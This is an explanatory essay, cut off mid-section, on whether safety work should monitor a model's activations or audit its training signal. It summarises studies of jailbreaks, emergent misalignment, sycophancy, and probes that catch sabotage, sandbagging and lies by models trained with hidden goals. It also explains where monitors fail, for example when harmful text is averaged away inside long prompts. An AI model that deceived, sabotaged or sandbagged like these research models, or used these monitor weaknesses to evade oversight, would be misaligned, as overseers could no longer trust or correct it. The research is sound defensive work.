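# Monitoring a model's activations or auditing its training signal: where safety effort should go

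## What is being compared and the two explanations of failure

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, but the training partly fails. Some models give advice on crimes when a user presents the request as fiction. Others agree with whatever the user seems to believe, or pass a programming test by tampering with it. A developer who wants fewer such failures can monitor the model's activations or audit its training signal.

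Safety effort can go into the model's activations or its training signal. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it handles a request. The developer can read them as the model runs, or train the model so that dangerous activations don't produce harmful output. The training signal is everything used in training to shape the model's behaviour, including example data, preference labels, reward models, tests and graders. The developer audits it by searching for errors that would teach unwanted behaviour.

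Monitoring a model's activations and auditing its training signal draw on the same engineers' time and computing power, and how to split these resources depends a good deal on why models fail. On the representation account, models fail because the internal states that keep them safe are unstable, or because something displaces those states while the model runs. On the competing training-signal account, models fail because training rewarded or demonstrated the wrong thing.

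### From training signal to output

Both accounts refer to a chain with four links. The training signal sets the weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed once the model is in use. The weights, applied to a request, produce activations, and the activations produce the output. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, trace nearly the same path, from data through internal structure to behaviour. They point out that most current alignment methods work by changing the data a model in effect learns from, and so reach the internal structure only indirectly.

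The signal arrives in stages. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of example conversations, whose answers the model learns to imitate. Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples to copy. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

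E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. The KL term is a penalty, with weight β, for straying from π₀. Nothing in the formula stands for what the developer wanted except *r*. If *r* scores flattery too highly, training pushes towards flattery.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, so an auditor has only the pairs to inspect. In reinforcement learning with graders, the reward comes from something that checks the work, such as a suite of software tests or another language model with marking instructions. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built two graders of the second kind, one that rewarded accurate answers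 and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became more malicious in general as training went on.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks how to make sure a ransomware attack succeeds. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models questions like this. The software splits the question into tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through the network's layers (80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models), and each layer uses its weights to update every vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. The network uses the activations at the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again until the answer is complete.

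An activation *h* with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector *v* of length one. The projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* lies along *v*. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions, and researchers often find a concept's direction by subtraction. Lu and colleagues took a model's average activation when it answered as an ordinary assistant, subtracted its average activation when it played other characters, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

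A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as harmful intent, from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is little more than a direction with a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe reads the activations of every token in the prompt at one middle layer, combines them into a score and compares it with a threshold. If the ransomware question scores above the threshold, the system can run a safeguard instead of just continuing to answer. This is activation monitoring, which uses the activations of a live request and does not change the weights.

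Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training are harder to classify because both train the model's weights but target its activations. This training happens before anyone asks the ransomware question. Circuit-breaker training moves the activations for harmful content away from their original values, so that the model cannot continue coherently. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in the worst way it can find and trains the model to behave well anyway. Each method also needs its own training examples, so a developer who uses either one adds to the training signal and could introduce errors.

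A training-signal audit takes place at the start of the process, ideally before the final weights exist. Any effect it has is already in the weights when the model receives a question.

### The representation account

A jailbreak is an input written to get a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions plainly, the three models they tested gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the prompt also told the model to play a character likely to comply, the rate rose to 65.3% to 88.5%. The weights were identical in both conditions, so the difference arose after the prompt came in. This is the intuition behind the representation account.

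In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF and similar methods, because they supervise outputs, create refusal states inside the model but leave intact the states that lead to harmful text. An attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. On their view, the representation that generates a given harmful output does not depend on which prompt elicited it, so a defender who controls the representation need not anticipate the endless prompts attackers can invent. This is an empirical claim, and if a model can reach the same harmful text through several different states, guarding one of them achieves much less.

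The best short case for the account is an intervention by Lu and colleagues that they call activation capping. At a band of layers in the later part of the network, they replaced each activation *h* by

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ a floor set from typical values. An activation whose projection is above τ stays as it was; one that has fallen below goes back up to exactly τ. This cut harmful responses to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on the benchmarks they ran, and without any retraining. They conclude that training after the pretraining stage steers a model towards its assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there. Nor does the drift require an attacker: conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved activations the same way. Still, some two fifths of the harmful responses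 survived the capping, so displacement along this one axis cannot be all that goes wrong.

### The training-signal account

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, seems to have a different cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, suggests that a model may learn it because raters gave better feedback to answers that matched their own views. In this explanation, no attacker has to push the model out of its normal state. The model may well flatter users in its normal state, and a monitor that looks for departures from that state would then miss the flattery.

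The best support for the account comes from controlled training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues followed up by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and separately on right answers to the same questions, so that only the answers differed. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned.

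Jailbreaks also fit the account, though less neatly. Wei and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *DART* (2026), traced them to competing objectives, where training for helpfulness overrides training for safety, and to mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails to carry over to new patterns of attack.

Auditing is less suited to catching mismatched generalisation, where the signal may contain no wrong examples but lacks some right ones. Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction between specification gaming, where the signal gives an incentive that its designers did not want, and goal misgeneralisation, where the signal fits several goals and the model learns an unintended one. An auditor who searches for errors can hope to find the cause of specification gaming, but goal misgeneralisation can come from a signal that would pass inspection. This difficulty is usually called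 underspecification, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the root of misalignment in general.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Imagine that training could settle on a simple but misaligned solution *u* or on a complex, aligned solution *v* that fits the data better. Their formula for Bayesian learning from *n* samples implies that *u* is the more probable outcome roughly when

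(λ*ᵥ* − λ*ᵤ*) · log *n* > *n* · (*Lᵤ* − *Lᵥ*)

where *L* is the average loss on the data and λ a measure of complexity. The right-hand side grows faster, so enough data eventually favours *v*. With invented values, a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the misaligned solution stays ahead until about 9,100 samples. The theory covers idealised Bayesian inference, and it is only a hypothesis that ordinary training behaves the same way. But if it does, correct data can produce a misaligned model for a good part of the run.

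### One failure, two causes

The two accounts can both be true of the same failure, because training produces the representations. Emergent misalignment is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the bad-advice training, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had become more active. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. The bad advice had made the feature more active, which in turn drove the behaviour. The feature is the proximate cause, described by the representation account, and the bad advice is the earlier cause, described by the training-signal account. Shah and colleagues likewise sort the causes of misalignment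 into incorrect inputs to training and flawed cognition in the model, but they list sycophancy under both and concede that the categories may not be clearly separable.

Each account also has a version too weak to be useful. Everything inside a trained network came from training, so in some sense the training signal caused every failure. Every output passes through activations, so some edit to the activations would presumably have prevented almost any failure. Neither observation helps a developer decide where to spend money. The useful version of the training-signal account is that some identifiable part of the signal was wrong and that correcting it would have prevented the failure. The useful version of the representation account is that there is a recognisable safe state, that the model left it, and that the same repair works across many prompts.

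### What would separate them

In those stronger versions the accounts make different predictions. If the representation account is right about a failure, restoring the internal state should restore safe behaviour while the weights and the prompt stay as they are. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) sets out one way to check. It splits an activation of the unsafe model into two parts,

*h* = *h*⊥ + α*v*

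where *v* is a direction associated with refusal and α the amount of it present. It then shifts α towards its value in the original, safe model and leaves the rest, *h*⊥, untouched. If refusals come back, and changes along random directions do not bring them back, the displaced state was doing the work. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) runs the check both ways, adding the missing component to harmful prompts wrapped in role-play to see whether refusals rise, and removing it from plain harmful prompts to see whether they fall.

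Intervention matters because a correlation between an internal state and a failure would not show that the state causes the failure. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) links the success of an unchanged attack to the model's position along a learned axis, but explicitly does not claim that the axis is a cause. Even when inducing a state produces a failure, that state may not be what usually causes it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the persona experiments on four open-weight models. In two of them, the features that best induced misalignment failed to remove it consistently from the misaligned versions.

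If the training-signal account is right, correcting the signal and retraining should remove the failure. Guarding the state should leave the source of the failure in place, so the failure would return if the guard were switched off, and the next model trained on the same data would need a guard too. The guard also wouldn't affect anything else the faulty signal taught through unguarded states.

Emergent misalignment fits the predictions of both accounts, so it cannot decide between them. Wang and colleagues also removed it by fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 benign samples, but this supports the training-signal account less than it seems to, because the new samples repaired the weights after the bad data had changed them. The comparison between right and wrong answers is a better test, because the model trained on right answers was never exposed to the bad data. Failures that only one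 of the two remedies fixes are more informative for setting a budget. Examples are a jailbreak that still succeeds after the data has been thoroughly cleaned, or flattery that no monitor can distinguish from the model's ordinary behaviour.

A probe is worth using only if a model's activations show signs of danger in a form the probe can read, early enough for someone to act. Auditing a reward model is worthwhile only if the reward model contains an error, someone can find it, and that error caused the model being trained to learn the unwanted behaviour. Every method a developer might use depends on conditions like these, so we can ask of each one what must be true of failures for it to work.

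## Probes that read activations while the model runs

A probe learns from labelled text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude models generate roughly 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. A developer runs each text through the model being guarded and saves the activations, usually from a layer near the middle.

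Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions, then looks for a direction *w* and an offset *b* that separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones. For an activation *h* the probe computes

*p* = σ(⟨*w*, *h*⟩ + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so *p* can serve as a probability of harm. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce a penalty, which is −log *p* for a harmful text and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. The penalty is 0.9 for a harmful text that gets *p* = 0.4 and 4.6 for one that gets *p* = 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most to it. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters to learn, compared with billions in the language model.

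A prompt has one activation per token, though, and the developer needs one score per prompt. The simplest solution is to average the token scores, known as mean pooling. For *n* tokens with activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, the score is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ ⟨*w*, *h*ⱼ⟩

and σ(*f*(*x*) + *b*) gives the probability for the whole prompt.

Finally, the developer picks a threshold and decides what happens when the probe's score exceeds it. The system might refuse, run a check that takes more compute, or alert a human reviewer. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Google's Gemini models, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on a separate validation set. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. Another developer could reasonably choose other weights and get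 a very different monitor from the same probe.

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its average token score is above 0, and each token scores +4 in a harmful passage and −1 in harmless text. A 200-token prompt with a 50-token harmful passage averages (50 × 4 − 150 × 1) / 200 = +0.25, so the probe flags it. If the same passage is in a 100,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9975, so the probe misses it. An entirely harmless prompt would score almost the same, at −1.

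Cunningham, Peng and colleagues dealt with this by changing how the probe scores a prompt, but not how it is trained. They computed a moving average of the token scores, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and used the highest value as the prompt's score. A short run of high-scoring tokens then counts the same whatever surrounds it.

An attention probe instead learns which tokens to take seriously. A small network first turns each activation *h*ⱼ into a vector *y*ⱼ. The probe then has several "heads", each with a query vector *q*ₖ that sets how much a token counts and a value vector *v*ₖ that scores it:

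*f*(*x*) = Σₖ [ Σⱼ exp(⟨*q*ₖ, *y*ⱼ⟩) · ⟨*v*ₖ, *y*ⱼ⟩ / Σⱼ exp(⟨*q*ₖ, *y*ⱼ⟩) ]

This is still a weighted average, so the other tokens can still outweigh a harmful one if the prompt is long enough. If one harmful token gets a weight of e⁸ (about 2,981) and every other token gets 1, the harmful token has 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. In a prompt of a million tokens it has 0.3%.

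Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum in a design they call MultiMax:

*f*(*x*) = Σₖ maxⱼ ⟨*v*ₖ, *y*ⱼ⟩

Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text cannot dilute the score. But a million harmless tokens are a million chances for one to score high by accident. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used probes on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to pick out conversations where a lot might depend on the answer. As a compromise, one of its designs averages the scores within every short window of neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues combined these rolling windows, ten tokens wide, with attention weights, and chose the resulting probe for most of their further experiments.

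### Probes against language models

The Gemini probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations, with harmful and harmless examples of both. They set the threshold using only short prompts. The test added long prompts and two collections of jailbreaks, none of which were used in training or validation. No prompt appeared in more than one split. The ordinary traffic used for training and testing also came from different Google products.

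The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a similar procedure produced the harmful ones. On these the designs came apart much as the arithmetic above would suggest:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
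| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a classifier | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts solved the problem directly, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations of so many million-token prompts do not fit in the accelerators' memory. Rolling windows gave most of the benefit with training on short prompts alone. Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the two they kept both used MultiMax-type pooling.

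Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe. The best probes came close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Ordinary traffic counts for so much in the weighted error that a low figure can hide many missed attacks. The rolling-window probe has a weighted error of 2.64%, yet it missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of those from automated red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system), compared with 14% and 21% for Flash. The researchers also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, where the attacker adjusts to the defence. Google nonetheless put probes informed by this work into production.

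### Cascades

Probes are cheap because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A developer can therefore run the probe on everything and save the language model for the cases the probe finds suspicious or unclear. The cost of such a cascade for each exchange is

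*C* = *C*₁ + *f* · *C*₂

where *C*₁ is the cost of the probe, *C*₂ the cost of the language model and *f* the share of harmless traffic that reaches it. Harmful traffic hardly affects the bill because there is so little of it.

In the Gemini cascade, the probe clears cases that score below a lower threshold, flags those above a higher one, and defers the rest to a language model. When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Flash, Kramár and colleagues measured a lower error than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

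Adding a weaker monitor to a stronger one can improve detection if the two make different mistakes, and the Anthropic data suggest that probes and language-model classifiers do. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than those of two such classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two classifiers.

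A cascade can also sit inside the probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear score with terms of higher degree in the pooled activation *z*:

*s* = *w*₀ + ⟨*w*, *z*⟩ + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ · ⟨*u*ₖᵣ, *z*⟩ᵏ, with *k* = 2, 3, …

Each term of degree *k* captures combinations of *k* neurons. The monitor computes the linear part first and adds the next term only if the result is uncertain. On a set of harmful and harmless prompts, this performed about as well as the full polynomial and used only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. It needs no outside model, but it presumably loses some of the benefit of a second monitor with different weaknesses.

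Anthropic's cascade is the most thoroughly tested. Its original Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked Claude's inputs and outputs. According to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they required 23.7% more compute and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. In the new system, a linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The probe's score then counts for 55% of the final score and the classifier's for 45%.

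Scoring an answer as the model writes it makes training harder, because the label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score every unfinished version of it. If two exchanges begin with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the penalty towards the tokens with the highest harm scores, so a low score on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing to the penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, which stops a single token with an unusually high score from raising an alarm.

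The system ran on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a monitor scores exchanges without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It used about 40 times less compute than a single language-model classifier that reads every exchange. That classifier used 50% more compute than the previous generation, so the system used about 29 times less than the previous generation. The probe was not solely responsible for the reduction in refusals, since an intermediate version with two language models and no probe refused 0.036% of production traffic.

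Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. This is about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. Because the new rate is based on a single event, its standard 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, and includes the previous generation's rate.

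The red-teamers attacked the whole cascade, so it is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from the probe. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than its internal representations. But in the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be weaker under direct attack, partly because they belong to the model that the attacker is working on.

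### When harm is rare

Refusal rates like 0.05% look very small until one multiplies them by the traffic of a large service. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it produces 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones:

0.9 × 100 = 90 and 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

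Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the system refuses whenever the probe fires, it will refuse about 10,000 harmless requests a day. If it sends every alarm to human reviewers, they will spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations.

If a language model then screens the alarms and passes on 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. That makes 46% of the remaining alarms real, and a small team could read all of them. The language model drops only four or five harmful exchanges, in addition to the 10 that the probe missed.

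The assumed 1% is plausible. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. But that probe has a much looser threshold than the one in the example, so the classifier should easily clear most of what it escalates. Harmless exchanges that set off a strict probe probably look more like real harm, and a second monitor may well clear a smaller share of them.

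Lowering the probe's threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. If the probe caught 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges and flagged 5.5% of the rest, the language model would have about 550,000 exchanges to check each day. If the language model still caught 95% of the harmful exchanges it checked and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would leave 94 true alarms and 5,500 false ones. Compared with the stricter threshold, the developer would catch eight or nine more harmful exchanges and have 5,400 more false alarms to deal with. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad one missed case is, so the answer would differ between a weapons recipe and a rude poem.

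### From a score to an alarm

Studies of probes mostly report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no service would tolerate, so a high value may be a poor guide to the alarms a developer will get.

In one of the four tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured how well monitors recognised high-stakes inputs. A monitor that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.940, and adding activations raised it to 0.957. With thresholds intended to keep false alarms below 5%, the text-only monitor caught 38% of the high-stakes inputs and the combined one caught 64%. The small difference in AUROC hid how much the activations helped, and both scores made the monitors look better than they were. Some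 of the misses came from cautious thresholds, since Gao had only 69 harmless cases to set them with. The combined monitor raised false alarms on less than 1% of harmless inputs.

In another test, the monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, one probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so, even though its AUROC was 0.922. Thirty-eight cases are few, and Gao labels the test as having too little support. Other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, had rates of 19% to 20% on new data.

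Setting a threshold also takes more data than one might expect. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α, a developer needs at least

*m* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases, even if the threshold sits above every one of them. For α = 5% this gives 59. For the 0.1% in the base-rate example it gives 2,995, all drawn from the traffic that the monitor will actually face.

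Agents add another difficulty because a monitor may score every step of a task. If the probe raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps and the steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. Real steps are probably correlated, which would lower the figure. Either way, a developer has to choose the threshold based on the false-alarm rate per task, since a single false alarm can stop the user's work partway through.

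### Probes for sabotage and lies

The probes described so far monitor for misuse by people. Probes can also monitor for misbehaviour by the model, such as reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted) or sabotage. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to know are false. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a statement. In most of that half, the conversation shows that the statement is false, for instance because a tool has just returned a different answer, so the researchers could label it without working out what the model believed.

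To test whether probes could catch sabotage, researchers gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, followed by an answer. The monitor's score is the difference between the probe's readings of "No" and "Yes". On two sets of agent tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%. Among language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, the best reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

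The gap was again wider at a practical threshold. With false alarms on 1% of steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they used to measure detection. As calculated in the previous section, a 1% rate per step would also give a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 100 independent harmless steps. The agents were also following instructions to sabotage their tasks, and a model that did so unprompted might have different activations.

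More surprisingly, probes can detect lies that no reader could detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models, each fine-tuned to have a different hidden goal, deny the same goal. The denials looked alike, but only one model was lying. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was above 90% for five, just over 80% for two and 63% for the last. Seven of these models came from earlier work in which probes had been ineffective, so the new study's larger and more varied training set, or its more flexible probes, may explain the improvement.

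A simpler method, however, did about as well. The researchers asked each model about its goal and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting it and to denying it. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. On this test, at least, a developer with access to the model's output probabilities would gain little from the probe.

### What a probe assumes

A probe can detect a property only if the model represents it in a form the probe can read. The probe's AUROC was 63% on a model that had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose and to deny it, but rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example the model may not believe it has the goal, so its denial would not be a lie that the probe could detect.

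Detection can depend heavily on context. They trained their eighth model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally for free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. When free users asked, it flagged 2% of the same denials, no more than its false alarm rate, so a developer who had tested only the free version would have found nothing wrong.

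The model must also represent the property the same way in deployment as in the probe's training data. A change of subject matter can alter the representation. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, on the same model, had an AUROC of just 63.0%. A variant that relates each activation to a fixed set of reference examples reached 75.3%.

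Differences in hardware and software matter much less. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and ran them with batch sizes and numerical precisions different from those used in training. The ranking of examples changed little, but the number of individual verdicts that changed was two to nine times what the accuracy figures would lead one to expect. Updates to the model are a bigger worry. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that checking the false-alarm rate at the deployed threshold detects most damaging updates, while checking the ranking misses most of them.

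Neither assumption is about what caused the failure, so probes can work even if the representation account is false. Researchers had trained the models with hidden goals to behave as they did, so those models clearly fit the training-signal account, and the probes still caught most of their lies. A probe for flattery could also work on a model whose reward model had scored flattery too highly, if flattery and sincere praise produce different activations.

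## Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change the model's weights, so they need no separate detector after training. The defence adds no computation to each request and stays with the weights if someone else runs the model, whereas a person who downloads an open-weight model need not run its developer's probes. However, correcting excessive refusals requires training the model again, while a developer can raise a probe's threshold in minutes. The retrained model also produces no alerts for a human to review, although Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has acted.

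### Rerouting harmful activations

Circuit-breaker training uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Every text goes through two models, a frozen copy of the original and the model in training. Let *h* be an activation in the frozen copy and *h*′ the activation for the same token and layer in the model in training. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

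*L*₁ = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), where cos(*h*, *h*′) = ⟨*h*, *h*′⟩ / (‖*h*‖ · ‖*h*′‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between them:

*L*₂ = ‖*h* − *h*′‖

Suppose activations have only two numbers and a harmful text gives *h* = (3, 4) in the original model. Training starts with *h*′ = *h*, so the rerouting loss is 1. If training moves *h*′ to (4.8, 1.4), the cosine and the loss both fall to 0.8. At (4, −3) the activations are perpendicular and the loss is 0. Turning *h*′ further, towards (−3, −4), would make the cosine negative, but the maximum in the formula keeps the loss at 0. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of *h*′, so it is 0 at (8, −6) too, and Zou and colleagues found that activations often grew much longer after a circuit breaker acted.

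The same updates also affect harmless text. If they move a harmless activation from (2, −1) to (2.3, −0.6), the retain loss is 0.5. At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) · *L*₁ + α(*t*/2*T*) · *L*₂

For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps. The rerouting loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with almost none. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, so the example above would give 7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 7.25. At the last step both are 5. Training therefore displaces the harmful activations first and gives increasing weight to undoing the damage elsewhere. The run took 20 minutes on a single accelerator.

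A real activation has thousands of directions perpendicular to it, and the loss does not specify which one to use. The later layers learned to continue a harmful text from *h*, but they now receive an activation nearly perpendicular to it, so the output tends to break down. In one test, Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer. The cosine began to fall at layer 10, the first of the two layers they had trained on, before the model had generated any text.

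The harmful examples have to produce the activations that the developer wants to displace, which is difficult when the model already refuses well. Zou and colleagues solved this by removing the request from some examples and keeping only the harmful answer, so that the model processed the answer without first starting to refuse. They also added refusals to Llama 3's retain set. Without these, the model became more robust but less capable.

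### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They compared it with a form of adversarial training that trained Mistral 7B on prompts from one automated attack. The first three rows of the table give the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| | Mistral 7B | with adversarial training | with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | with circuit breakers |
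|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Average, plain requests and nine attacks | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Most successful attack | 95.0% | 68.7% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| Conversation benchmark (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Refusals of harmless real requests | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

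These figures were remarkable for June 2024, since adversarial training had greatly reduced Mistral's quality and still left it vulnerable to attacks unlike the one used in training. Circuit breakers needed no examples of attacks. They also reduced Llama 3's compliance with requests for harmful actions from 58% to 8% when it was acting as an agent. But the models were small, and Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce.

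In the same study, Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with probes trained on the same two collections of text, stopping the answer whenever a probe flagged a token. When the methods refused harmless requests at about the same rate, harmful requests to Llama 3 succeeded 3.1% of the time with circuit breakers, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe and 9.0% with a linear probe, averaged over five tests. On Mistral, the neural-network probe did better than circuit breakers in two of the five tests. The probes therefore provided a good part of the benefit without changing the model, but they had an easier test because no attacker optimised against them.

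### Training against perturbed activations

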